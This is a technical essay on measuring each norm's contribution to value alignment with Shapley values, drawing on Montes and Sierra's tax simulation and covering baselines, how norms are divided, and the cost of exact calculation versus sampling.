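In the invented game, the index of taxes and detection has two terms, each with a weight of 1/2. The second bracket is 0 − (−0.4) − 0 + 0 = 0.4 with the fine off and 0.6 − (−0.4) − 0 + 0 = 1.0 with the fine on, so the index is 0.7. The index of taxes and the fine is 0.3, as is the index of detection and the fine. Taxes therefore have positive interactions with both other norms, even though their share is 0. The two indices for taxes add up to 1.0, as do the two for detection, while the two for the fine add up to 0.6.

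For the real tax model, the fine's share alone is enough to narrow down the index of detection and the fine. The fine contributes only when the tax and detection norms are both on, so its share has only two terms that can be nonzero: c, its contribution when added to those two norms, and C, its contribution when added to all three other norms.

share of n4 = c/12 + C/4

index of n3 and n4 = c/6 + C/3 = 4/3 × (share of n4) + c/18

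Since c is a difference between two alignments, it lies between −2 and +2, so the last term can shift the index by at most 0.11. For fairness, the index is therefore between 0.45 and 0.67, which makes the two rules strong complements. For equality, where the norm set is monotone and the fine's share is 0.01, the index is at most about 0.02, so the same rules barely interact.

### Relations declared in advance

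*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) defines three relations between pairs of norms before anyone runs a simulation. Exclusive norms are incompatible, substitutable norms are interchangeable, and a norm generalises another if it covers everything the other regulates. An authority must not enact two norms related in any of these ways, because the result would be contradictory or redundant. A computer then looks for the best set of norms that contains no such pair.

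Their example is an airport with five candidate norms:

- All passengers may simply cross the border.
- All passengers must register their passports.
- All passengers must fill in a form.
- Local passengers must fill in the form.
- Visitors must fill in the form.

Free crossing excludes both passport registration and the general form. Registration and the general form are substitutes, and the general form generalises the two narrower form norms. If every norm counts equally, four sets of two norms tie for best. One combines free crossing with a form for local passengers. This looks like an oversight, since Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues explain the exclusivity by saying that an authority cannot let passengers simply cross and also require something of them. They had not declared free crossing incompatible with the narrower form norms, so the combination was allowed.

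Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) closed this gap in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. In a similar airport example, they declared free crossing exclusive with every other norm and added a consistency rule that exclusive norms may not promote the same value. That rule would fit poorly with the toll and the driving ban, which interfere with each other even though both serve to reduce traffic jams.

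Declared relations need no simulation, and they suit cases where two rules plainly contradict each other. But they only determine which sets of norms are allowed. Within an allowed set, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues add up the value support of the individual norms, and they prove that adding a norm always raises the total. Serramia and colleagues rank sets without numbers for this support, but they too assume that every candidate norm is beneficial. Neither scheme can represent a tax norm that lowers fairness until detection is in place.

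Complementarity is missing as well. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues note that an earlier study of automatic norm synthesis, led by Javier Morales, identified complementarity, substitutability and generalisation, but they kept only the last two and added exclusivity. Their three relations are all reasons not to enact two norms together, whereas the main lesson of the fairness case is that some norms are worth little without others.

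Montes and Sierra see no need for a notion of compatibility between norms in their approach. Each norm controls a different aspect of a round, so they regard the norms as compatible "by construction". The norms' requirements are indeed compatible, since a tax rate never contradicts a fine and the authorities can enforce any combination of permitted settings.

The claim is not true of the norms' effects. If compatible norms never make one another's results worse, the failed monotonicity tests count against the claim. Strictly speaking, the fall in fairness that the shares reveal occurs when the tax norm joins an empty coalition, so one norm does the harm without clashing with another. But the baseline also includes a rule that splits a fund equally. The fund happens to be empty until taxes fill it, and the split then benefits evaders. The give-way rules are a plainer example. Each governs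 a different car and both can be in force at once, but together they do worse than either alone.

Montes later developed a rule language in which norms can contradict each other and the one with the higher priority prevails. This settles which rule applies, but two rules that both apply can still have a bad joint effect.

### How each norm set serves the other value

Conflict can also arise between values. Montes and Sierra call a group of values compatible to degree d under a norm set if its alignment with each of them is at least d. The highest such degree is simply the lowest of the alignments. They measured how each norm set performs on the values it was not designed for:

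| Norm set designed for | Equality | Fairness | Both values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Both values | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Under the norm set for equality, wealth varies very little, but most evaders become the richest agents. The norm set for fairness reduces inequality as a side effect, because its uneven redistribution also impoverishes many honest agents. The semantics function for fairness covers only evaders, so it does not reflect the harm to honest agents.

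Measured against the baseline, the relationship between equality and fairness is nearly symmetrical. The equality set raises fairness by 0.31, from −0.59 to −0.28, and the fairness set raises equality by 0.26, from 0.34 to 0.60. A fairness score of −0.28 is still poor, since it means that only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest group, but that is more than the 20% who began there. In their 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra concluded that the relationship is not symmetrical, because pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness while pursuing fairness is somewhat congruent with equality. Comparing with the baseline is consistent with the shares, which also measure improvement over it.

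Montes and Sierra then searched for the norm set with the highest degree of compatibility. That set scores 0.74 for both values, while the set designed with the product score has a degree of 0.71. The small gain in equality comes with a loss of 0.14 in fairness. The new set is also harsher on evaders, with a 45% chance of detection and a fine of 85%, so tougher enforcement does not by itself produce a higher fairness score.

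The search has to average each value's score over the runs before taking the minimum. If half the runs scored 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other half the reverse, both alignments and the degree of compatibility would be 0.5. Taking the minimum within each run before averaging would give 0.

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) treats the two values as separate objectives in an adapted version of the tax model. Its algorithms search for norm sets in which neither value can improve without a loss in the other, and the simulated citizens then vote on these sets. The winning set scored 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality. The paper presents this as an improvement on Montes and Sierra, but the results are not directly comparable. The winning set has a 92% chance of detection, although the model caps it at 50%, and its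 redistribution fractions add up to 276% of the fund. The comparison also lists the −0.28 as 0.

The shares for a single value don't show these differences between values. Removing the fine from the set designed for equality would probably undo most of that set's gain in fairness, from −0.59 to −0.28, even though the fine's share for equality is only 0.01. Without the fine, a caught evader would pay only what an honest agent with the same wealth pays, and it would pay nothing in the rounds when it isn't caught. Little would then push evaders into the poorest group. Montes and Sierra did not publish this set's shares for fairness, but they would add up to 0.31, and the fine would probably account for a good part of that.

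## What counts as one norm, and what counts as its absence

Before calculating any shares, a designer has to decide what counts as a single norm and which settings a norm takes when it counts as switched off. Montes and Sierra made both decisions by hand for the tax model. Their method would have worked equally well with other choices, some of which would have given the four norms very different shares.

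### A baseline that freezes the society

Montes and Sierra strictly require only that a baseline respect the same limits as any other norm set. They add that a good baseline keeps the society in its initial state for any number of rounds, and they want this to hold in every possible run, not just on average.

With such a baseline, the alignment of the empty coalition is the score of the initial state. The shares then divide the credit for the moral progress the society makes from its first state to its last. Montes and Sierra decided against a baseline with an alignment of 0, which would describe a society with just enough regulation to reach an ethically neutral outcome.

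Montes and Sierra admit that they have no systematic method for finding a baseline, and that "mere intuition" was enough only because the tax model is so simple. They also changed their description of the idea. In 2021 they wanted the baseline to reflect a "lack of regulation", and in 2022 a "lack of evolution". These are different, because a society without rules doesn't usually stand still. In the 2022 paper, they mention that unregulated agents could in principle exchange money as they see fit. Their simulation leaves out such exchanges, so everything stops when the norms are off. At the junction described earlier, by contrast, both cars stand still only when both give-way rules are in force. Taken literally, the "lack of evolution" requirement would make that the baseline, although nobody would call it an absence of rules.

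Even in the tax model, the requirement that the state stay the same fixes only the baseline of the tax norm. The fund grows by 5% each round, so total wealth rises as soon as anyone pays tax, and the state can stay the same only if all five tax rates are zero. Without taxes, the other three norms have no effect, so their settings can take any permitted value.

Montes and Sierra chose equal fifths for the redistribution norm. Any other split would give the same alignment for the empty coalition and the full set, so it would change the norms' individual shares for equality but not their total of 0.61.

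### The equal payout inside the tax norm's share

A simplified calculation, which is not in either paper by Montes and Sierra, gives an idea of how much the division can change. It ignores evaders, leaving only the tax and redistribution norms. Everyone pays a flat 27%, close to the average of the five designed rates. When switched on, the redistribution norm returns the fund in equal fifths, close to the designed split. The Gini index starts at 0.333.

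Suppose first that the fund also goes back in equal fifths when the redistribution norm is off, as in the published baseline. In each round, an agent keeps 73% of its wealth and receives 0.27 × 1.05 = 0.2835 times the average wealth. Differences between agents shrink to 73% of what they were, while average wealth grows by a factor of 0.73 + 0.2835 = 1.0135. The Gini index measures differences relative to the average, so:

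Gini after one round = Gini before × 0.73 / 1.0135 ≈ Gini before × 0.72

Gini after ten rounds ≈ 0.333 × 0.72¹⁰ ≈ 0.013

The tax alone raises alignment from 0.333 to 0.975. Adding the redistribution norm changes nothing, because its designed setting is the same as its baseline. The Shapley value therefore credits the tax norm with the whole improvement of 0.64 and the redistribution norm with zero.

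Now suppose that, without a redistribution norm, each of the five groups receives a share of the fund equal to its initial share of all wealth: 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%. Under this baseline, too, nothing changes when there is no tax. With a tax, each group gets back what it paid plus 5%, so the relative gaps between groups stay the same. Wealth evens out only within each group, because its members split their part of the fund equally. After ten rounds the Gini index is still 0.32, which gives the tax alone an alignment of 0.359.

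share of tax norm = ½ × (0.359 − 0.333) + ½ × (0.975 − 0.333) ≈ 0.33

share of redistribution norm = ½ × (0.333 − 0.333) + ½ × (0.975 − 0.359) ≈ 0.31

The freeze requirement even permits a baseline that gives the entire fund to the richest group. The following table compares the three.

| Payout when the redistribution norm is off | Gini index with the tax alone | Share of tax norm | Share of redistribution norm |
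|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fifths | 0.013 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 4%, 12%, 20%, 28%, 36% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Everything to the richest group | 0.78 | −0.13 | 0.77 |

The society and the rules in force are the same in all three rows, so the tax norm's large share in the first row, and most of its published share of 0.50, include credit for an equal payout hidden in the baseline. The baseline also determines whether a norm is null and whether a norm set is monotone. The redistribution norm is null only in the first row, and the set is not monotone in the last row, because there the tax alone lowers alignment.

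The worked round for the equality set showed that collecting taxes barely changes the Gini index, although Montes and Sierra believe that it narrows the wealth distribution. In 2021 they added that a roughly equal payout shifts the distribution without changing its width. Working through one round of the flat tax, using the average wealth of the poorest and richest groups, shows where this explanation holds and where it fails.

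| Stage | Poorest group | Richest group | Gap | Gini index of the five averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 10 | 90 | 80 | 0.32 |
| After collection | 7.3 | 65.7 | 58.4 | 0.32 |
| After an equal payout | 21.5 | 79.9 | 58.4 | 0.23 |
| After a payout in proportion to wealth | 10.1 | 91.2 | 81.1 | 0.32 |

They are right about the absolute wealth gap, which narrows at collection and doesn't change during an equal payout, but wrong about the Gini index, which the equality score depends on. A proportional payout widens the absolute gap again, so even this narrowing lasts only if the money is paid out more equally than it was collected.

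The detection norm has a similar problem. An authority with no detection rule might still notice one evader in ten, and a baseline of 10% would satisfy the freeze requirement as well as the published 0% does. The 10% baseline would probably raise the tax norm's share for fairness above 0.19, because taxes harm fairness when evaders go unnoticed. Economists who measure how much taxes and benefits reduce inequality also have to choose a baseline.

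### Absence as a return to older rules

Montes conceded in 2023 that the first method "was not clear" about how to formalise adding or removing norms. Montes afterwards developed a rule language in which the rule with the higher priority prevails, and this gives a norm's absence a more concrete meaning. If the designer removes a new rule, the older default rules it overrode apply again.

Montes tried this on a fishing ground, an example that comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Two fishers start on the shore and can go to either of two spots, one of which is more productive. Under the default rules, fishers who meet at a spot can stay or leave, and if they meet again, they fight. Their relative strength determines each one's chance of winning. Montes then adds two sets of rules:

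- Race rules give a contested spot to whoever gets there first.
- Announcement rules let one fisher, Alice, declare a spot in advance and guarantee it to her if she goes there. If she goes elsewhere and meets the other fisher, a race decides.

Montes works out what rational fishers would do under each set of rules, rather than simulating random runs, and weights each outcome's score by its probability. The equality score uses the Gini index of the fishers' payoffs. The benevolence score is +1 if there has been no fight or race and −1 otherwise.

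| Rules in force | Equality, as Alice understands it | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Default rules | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Default and race rules | 0.76 | −1.00 |
| Default, race and announcement rules | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Under the default rules, the fishers fight about half the time. Under the race rules, they don't fight, but both still head for the same spot, so there is always a race. Under the announcement rules, Alice says she will go to the better spot and does so, and the other fisher goes to the remaining spot.

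Montes did not compute shares for these rules. The table contains three of the four alignments needed to divide the credit between the two additions, but not the one for the announcement rules without the race rules. If the announcement rules worked as well alone as with the race rules, their alignment with benevolence would be 1, and the shares would be −0.49 for the race rules and 1.51 for the announcement rules. If they had no effect alone, their alignment would be −0.02, and the shares would be 0.02 and 1.00. Both pairs add up to 1.02, the improvement over the default rules.

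A frozen baseline would give the new rules no credit for benevolence here, even though they prevent a fight that would otherwise happen half the time. In the initial state, the fishers are still on the shore and nobody has fought or raced, so that state scores +1 for benevolence, the same as the outcome under all the rules. The older rules are the better comparison for a designer deciding whether to repeal a rule, because they would come back into force.

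This makes the shares depend on history. Two fishing communities with identical rules would get different shares if one used to settle disputes by fighting and the other by drawing lots.

### The same dispute in machine learning

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain the output of machine-learning models have argued about baselines for years. Their players are features, the pieces of information a model receives, such as a loan applicant's age and income. The total to divide is the model's score for that applicant relative to some reference point. Most models need a value for every feature, so a feature cannot be missing, just as a tax system with a fund needs some rule for paying the fund out.

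Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways of switching features off. The results differed so much that they called the uniqueness of the Shapley value "meaningless" in this setting. The uniqueness theorem applies only after every coalition has been assigned a number, and those numbers depend on the choice of baseline. In the simplified tax calculation, all three rows of shares are correct Shapley values, so a designer cannot use the four properties to choose among them.

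Sundararajan and Najmi support Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with values from a fixed baseline, as Montes and Sierra do with absent norms. Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline as partly an advantage. For example, an explanation for someone refused a loan is more useful if it leaves out things the person cannot change, such as age, and using the applicant's real age in the baseline gives age no credit or blame.

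A designer who has to keep the existing tax rates could likewise use them as the tax norm's baseline. This would break the freeze requirement but suit the designer's decision better. In the norm set for equality, the other three norms' shares would then sum to everything those norms together add to a society that already has taxes, which is more than the sum of their published shares.

When no baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over several. Averaging the first two rows of the tax calculation gives the tax norm 0.49 and the redistribution norm 0.15. But the designer still has to choose the baselines and their weights.

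Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 methods of explanation in *Explaining by Removing* and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over the values an absent feature takes when the known features are the same. To do this for norms, the designer would need data on real tax systems. If the detection norm were absent, the designer would fill in the detection rates usually found alongside the same taxes, payouts and fines.

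This approach can give credit to features that do nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and seven of its ten features had no influence on the predictions. Averaging over matching cases gave these seven features credit, while Baseline Shapley gave them none. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an unused feature gets as much credit as a used one because the two are correlated. By the same logic, a norm on the colour of tax envelopes would get credit if well-run tax offices happened to prefer the same colour. The approach suits an observer who wants to know what a feature reveals, but it is less useful to a designer, who changes the rules directly.

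Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues review train a new model for every subset of features. The equivalent for norms would be to search for new settings each time a norm is switched off, so that the remaining norms can make up for its absence. Montes and Sierra keep the remaining settings as they are. A new search for each coalition would take far more computation, but if each search found the best possible settings, adding a norm could never lower alignment, because the search could always leave the new norm at its baseline. With no negative contributions, the norm set would be monotone, and a share of 0 would always identify a null norm. However, the shares would then measure how much the designer gains from having a norm available, instead of how much the norm contributes at its current settings.

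Setting every parameter to zero may not remove every norm, because, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* warns, zero can have an arbitrary meaning. Although a tax rate of zero means no tax, a speed limit of zero is the strictest limit possible.

The neutral baseline that Montes and Sierra rejected has more support in machine learning. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which studies a simple type of neural network, criticises a baseline that differs as much as possible from the case being explained, partly because it does not let users choose a reference value for the model's output. On the alignment scale, the natural reference value would be 0.

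Researchers had not settled on one baseline by 2025. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three in common use. One draws the missing values at random, another draws them from matching cases, and the third uses the causal structure of the data to work out what the missing values would be if someone fixed the known ones. The causal version comes closest to a repeal. To use it, a designer would have to work out what the authorities would do with the fund if they had a tax law but no law on redistribution, which would require a model of the authorities as well as the taxpayers.

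### Where one norm ends and another begins

Montes and Sierra let the designer decide how to divide the rules into norms, but advise that settings that share a constraint should belong to the same norm. The five fractions of the fund must add up to 1, so they all belong to the redistribution norm. If each were a separate norm, switching off only the richest group's fraction in the set designed for equality would raise that fraction from 13% to 20%, and the authorities would have to pay out 107% of the fund.

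The guideline does not settle the other divisions. The five tax rates have no common constraint, so they could be one norm or five. Detection and the fine could be a single enforcement norm. These choices change the shares without changing what happens to any agent.

In the hypothetical tax office with a detection norm and a fine norm, each was useless without the other, so each got 1/2 of the credit. Suppose the designer splits detection into two norms, one that requires banks to report accounts and one that requires inspectors to check the reports. If both are necessary, each of the three norms gets 1/3. Detection as a whole then gets 2/3, and the fine norm's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although the tax office works as before. If detection were split into k necessary norms, it would get k/(k + 1) of the credit.

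The effect depends on how the parts work together:

| How detection is organised | Detection in total | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| One norm | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two norms, each of which provides half the benefit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two norms, both necessary | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two norms, either of which is enough | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the last row, a detection norm adds something only if it comes after the fine and before the other detection norm. This happens in one of the six orders, so each detection norm gets 1/6. A rule's total credit rises when it is split into necessary steps and falls when it is split into interchangeable safeguards.

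The published shares are precise enough to estimate what merging two norms would do. In the norm set designed for fairness, detection has a share of 0.46 and the fine 0.42, which makes 0.88 for enforcement as a whole. The fine matters only in coalitions that also contain taxes and detection. When these three norms produce a joint gain, detection and the fine get 2/3 of it as separate norms, but only 1/2 as one. When redistribution is also involved, their part falls from 2/4 to 1/3. In both cases, the loss is 1/6 of the joint gain:

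share of merged norm = share of detection + share of fine − 1/6 × C

C is what the fine adds to the other three norms. The fine's share of 0.42 and the limits of the alignment scale put C between about 1.0 and 1.9. Merging the two norms would therefore reduce enforcement's credit from 0.88 to somewhere between 0.56 and 0.71, and the tax and redistribution norms would get the rest.

One way to prevent this is to divide the credit first between detection and the fine, and then between the two parts of detection. The fine keeps its 1/2, and each part of detection gets 1/4. Sundararajan and Najmi criticise a similar, layer-by-layer method for neural networks. For a product of three equal factors, it gives 1/2 to one factor and 1/4 to each of the others, and which factor gets 1/2 depends only on the order of multiplication. This breaks symmetry, because all three factors are equally necessary.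 Grouping norms by the existing chapters of a legal code may be easier to justify than choosing an order of multiplication, but the shares then depend on how the drafters arranged the code.

A designer could also introduce an adjustable norm in small steps, such as by raising a tax one percentage point at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show that dividing every feature into ever smaller steps can give different credits from switching each feature on all at once. In their example, the outcome is the cube of x + y, which reaches 216 as x rises from 0 to 5 and y from 0 to 1. Switching each variable on all at once gives x a credit of 170 and y a credit of 46. Very small steps in random order give x 180 and y 36, which matches the 5-to-1 ratio of their sizes. Sundararajan and Najmi find the second result somewhat more principled in this case. For norms, however, small steps would require the designer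 to simulate many partly introduced rules that nobody intends to enact.

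## From four norms to twenty: computing cost and sampling

Once the designer has chosen the norms and a baseline, only the simulations remain. Four norms take 8,000 runs of the tax model, a small job for any computer. But real bodies of rules contain more norms, and each extra norm doubles the number of coalitions.

### The VALAWAI calculator

The *Shapley calculator*, the software version of Montes and Sierra's method, is part of the VALAWAI project. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the project in *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions* as an effort to build a toolbox for AI that can acquire values and decide which actions are morally acceptable. The European Innovation Council, which funds VALAWAI, reports that the project is nearing its final phase and consolidating its open-source toolbox. VALAWAI's *C2* lists the calculator in a group of components for "reflection",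 alongside others that rate medical treatments for values such as patient autonomy and justice.

The calculator needs a model of the society, a semantics function, the norm set and its baseline settings, and it returns the share of one norm at a time. The documentation describes a sum over all coalitions and lists no option for sampling them. Random sampling takes place only in the *Alignment calculator*.

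Computing a single norm's share requires the alignments of all 2ⁿ coalitions, half with the norm and half without it. The other norms' shares use the same alignments, so these are worth storing. With 20 norms, rerunning all the simulations for each norm would multiply the work by 20.

Storing results also affects whether the shares add up. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, calculated Shapley values for the parts of a prompt to a language model, whose answers vary at random just as simulation runs do. The telescoping sum works only if each intermediate result has the same value when it is added as when it is subtracted. If the software draws a new result each time, the two values no longer cancel, and the total is off by a random amount. Naudot and colleagues show that storing each coalition's result restores the exact total, but they warn that it can also make a random process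 look more certain than it is. For norms, this means that the shares can be noisy even when they add up exactly.

### What exact shares cost

If the designer simulates each coalition 500 times, as Montes and Sierra do, the number of runs is:

runs = 2ⁿ × 500

This gives 8,000 runs for four norms, 512,000 for ten and about 524 million for twenty. At a hundredth of a second per run, four norms would take 80 seconds and twenty would take about two months. The brute-force test for a monotone norm set would grow from 32 comparisons to about 10.5 million. Montes and Sierra call that test feasible for their small example but do not recommend it in general, and they leave larger models to future work.

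Without further knowledge of the society, no exact method can skip a coalition. Every norm's share is calculated from the alignments of all coalitions, with a plus sign for those that include the norm and a minus sign for those that do not. A missing alignment could lie anywhere between −1 and +1, and the share depends on its value. With 20 norms, however, one missing alignment would change the share very little. A coalition of ten norms that includes the norm in question has a weight of 1 in 1.8 million, so even an error of 2, the full width of the alignment scale, would change the share by only about a millionth. This is why estimates from a small fraction of the coalitions can be good.

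The Shapley value can be hard to compute exactly even when a short formula gives the number for every coalition. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing it is #P-complete for weighted voting, and Kazutoshi Ando later proved it #P-hard for games in which players share the cost of the cheapest network that connects them. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem.

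Some games have enough structure to avoid the difficulty, and Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) list several in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*. In one kind, which Deng and Papadimitriou also studied, every pair of players has a weight, and a coalition's number is the sum of the weights of the pairs inside it. Each player's Shapley value is then half the total weight of the pairs it belongs to. If norms interacted only in pairs, a designer with 20 norms would need 211 coalitions (the baseline, 20 single norms and 190 pairs), or about 105,000 runs.

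Another approach describes the game as a list of rules, such as "if taxes and detection are both on, add 0.4". The time to calculate the shares grows in proportion to the length of the list. The invented game with taxes, detection and a fine needs only three rules, one for each nonzero dividend. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) extends exact calculation to games that a chain or tree of small tables of numbers can represent.

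Norms pose a difficulty because a simulation produces alignments rather than a list of rules. A designer who assumed that norms interact only in pairs would calculate the wrong shares for the tax system designed for fairness, because its trap for evaders depends on all four norms.

Partial knowledge of how the norms interact still reduces the number of simulations. Because nothing happens without taxes and the fine does nothing without detection, Montes and Sierra could have simulated seven coalitions instead of sixteen. With twenty norms, if all the others depended on one norm, the number of runs would halve to about 262 million. If the norms instead formed two groups of ten whose effects on alignment add up, the designer could treat each group as a separate game and would need only about a million runs. But a score based on the Gini index rarely splits that way, because all the norms act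 on the same distribution of wealth.

### Sampling the orders

The share is an average over orders, and a designer can estimate an average from a random sample. Irwin Mann and Shapley himself did this for voting games in the early 1960s. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits the version for all cooperative games to Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada, who published it in 2009. Applied to norms, it works as follows:

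1. Put the norms in a random order.
2. Find the alignment of the baseline.
3. Switch the norms on one at a time in that order. After each step, find the new alignment and credit the change to the norm just added.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each norm's credits.

Evaluating one order of n norms requires computing n + 1 alignments and gives one marginal contribution per norm. In the invented game, suppose the first order is detection, taxes, fine and the second is fine, taxes, detection. In the first order, alignment stays at 0 when detection and taxes are added, then rises to 0.6 with the fine, which gets all the credit. In the second, the fine adds 0, taxes subtract 0.4 and detection adds 1.0. The averages after two orders are −0.2 for taxes, 0.5 for detection and 0.3 for the fine, while the true shares are 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimates add up to 0.6 after any number of orders,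 so the designer cannot use their sum to decide when to stop sampling.

Castro and colleagues estimated the error with the central limit theorem. Maleki and colleagues object that this is strictly valid only as the number of orders goes to infinity, and that nobody can say how far off it is for a finite sample. They use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which holds for any sample size:

P( |estimate − share| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 × exp( −2mε² / r² )

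Here m is the number of orders, ε is the error the designer can tolerate, and r is the width of the range in which marginal contributions lie. Alignment lies between −1 and +1, so a change in alignment lies between −2 and +2, and r is 4. To keep the probability of a larger error below δ, the designer sets the right-hand side to at most δ and solves for m:

m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 16 × ln(40) / 0.005, or about 11,800 orders. The number of norms does not appear in the formula, so adding norms increases the computation only by making each order longer.

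This guarantee covers one norm. To cover all of them at once, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) adds up each player's probability of a large error, which replaces 2/δ with 2n/δ. For 20 norms, the requirement rises to about 21,400 orders, less than double the number for one norm.

### One run per coalition

One run per coalition in these orders is enough. Simulating each coalition 500 times would still take about 124 million runs for 20 norms. Alignment is the expected score of the final state, so the score of a single run is correct on average, however noisy, and so is the difference between two such scores. That difference also lies between −2 and +2, like the difference between two true alignments, so Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged. The designer does have to make new runs for each new order.

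The cost for 20 norms is then 11,800 orders × 21 coalitions, or about 250,000 runs, roughly one two-thousandth of the 524 million.

That comparison flatters sampling a little, because 500 runs per coalition is more than full enumeration needs when there are many coalitions to average over. The fair test gives both methods the same target. For enumeration, Hoeffding's inequality applied to the weighted sum of all the runs gives:

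runs per coalition ≥ 4 × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) × Σ c²

where c is the weight of a coalition's alignment in the norm's share and the sum covers all coalitions. With four norms, Σ c² is 1/3 and the requirement is 984 runs per coalition. With twenty norms it is only 32.

| Norms | All coalitions, 500 runs each | All coalitions, enough runs for an error of 0.05 | Random orders, one run per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
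| 4 | 8,000 | 15,700 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 512,000 | 140,000 | 130,000 |
| 20 | 524 million | 34 million | 250,000 |
| 30 | 537 billion | 15 billion | 366,000 |

For four norms, enumeration needs about a quarter as many runs as sampling. There are only 24 orders, and a designer who draws from them at random 11,800 times spends runs reducing uncertainty about the order that evaluating all 16 coalitions would remove completely. By this measure, enumeration needs fewer runs for up to nine norms. Montes and Sierra's 8,000 runs guarantee an error of at most 0.07 for each share, and the actual errors are probably much smaller, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation in the scores.

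An error of 0.05 may still be too large to be useful. In the tax system designed for equality, redistribution had a share of 0.03 and the fine 0.01. The shares of 20 norms add up to at most 2, so their average cannot exceed 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 25 times as many orders, which raises the total for 20 norms to 6.2 million runs.

A designer who knows that the contributions vary little needs far fewer orders. Maleki and colleagues' other formula, based on Chebyshev's inequality, requires σ² / (δε²) orders, where σ is the standard deviation of the contributions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that is 320 orders for an error of 0.05, or 6,720 runs for 20 norms. But σ has to include the noise from using single runs. This noise is considerable because, with only ten evaders, the fairness score of one run moves in steps of 0.2. Starting every run in an order from the same initial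 wealth removes some of the noise without biasing the result.

Sampling has a drawback that the table leaves out. A designer can show that a norm set is not monotone by finding a step that lowers alignment and repeating both simulations often enough to rule out chance, but sampling cannot establish that none of the 10.5 million steps lowers alignment. For a large norm set, the designer therefore cannot confirm monotonicity, and without it a share of 0 does not identify a null norm. The leave-one-out losses, by contrast, need only 21 alignments for 20 norms.

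### Where single runs fail

Using one run per coalition works because alignment is an average over runs. This reasoning does not apply to the degree of compatibility between several values, which is the lowest of their alignments.

In the earlier example, half the runs scored 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other half the reverse. The degree of compatibility was 0.5, but the minimum of the two scores in any single run is 0. If each score is averaged over two runs before taking the minimum, the result is 0.25 on average. With 100 runs it is 0.46, and with 500 runs 0.48. The estimate is always too low on average because the minimum picks whichever of the two averages chance has pushed down.

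Sampling more orders does not remove the bias, because every order repeats it. Suppose both scores are exactly 0.5 in every run until a new norm turns the outcome into this coin toss. The degree of compatibility stays the same, so the norm's contribution is 0, but estimating it from single runs gives −0.5 every time. A norm that made outcomes more predictable would get undeserved credit in the same way.

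The bias is largest when two alignments are close together, as in the norm set that Montes and Sierra designed for the highest compatibility, where both were 0.74. It disappears if the same value scores lowest in every run. Otherwise, the designer has to go back to many runs per coalition to reduce it, and using 500 brings the total for 20 norms back to 124 million runs. Montes and Sierra's product of equality and fairness avoids the problem because they multiply the two scores within each run and then average.

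The VALAWAI toolbox also has a component for this measure, the *Value compatibility calculator*, but its printed formula has a maximum where Montes and Sierra's has a minimum. For the tax system designed for equality, which scores 0.95 for equality and −0.28 for fairness, the printed formula would give a compatibility of 0.95. This may be a mistake in the documentation and not in the software.

### Getting more out of each simulation

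Sampling random orders is simple but wasteful, since each simulated coalition contributes to the estimates for only one or two norms. Most work on better estimators comes from machine learning, where the players are usually the features of a model's input.

Maleki and colleagues proposed stratified sampling, which samples each coalition size separately. A norm's share is the average, over all sizes from 0 to n − 1, of its mean contribution to coalitions of that size. Suppose one of 20 norms adds nothing to coalitions of fewer than ten norms and 0.4 to coalitions of ten or more. Without simulation noise, one sample of each size gives its share of 0.2 exactly, whereas random orders would include too many or too few large coalitions by chance.

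Their tighter error bound does not apply to norms, because it relies on contributions having a narrower range in small coalitions than in large ones, and alignment has the same limits at every coalition size. Their procedure also samples for each norm separately, so it needs 40 simulations to get one contribution for each of 20 norms, while one random ordering of the norms needs 21.

Regression makes fuller use of each simulation. The idea is to predict a coalition's alignment by starting from the baseline and adding one fixed number for each norm that is on. The predictions have to be exact for the baseline and the full set. For the other coalitions, the designer chooses the numbers that minimise the squared errors, giving a coalition of s norms the weight

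1 / [ s × (n − s) × (number of coalitions of size s) ]

With these weights, the best numbers are the Shapley values. For the toll and the driving ban, the two numbers must add up to 0.1, the alignment with both norms on. The toll alone achieves 0.4 and the ban alone 0.5, and the squared error is smallest when the numbers miss both by the same amount. This gives 0 for the toll and 0.1 for the ban, the same shares as before.

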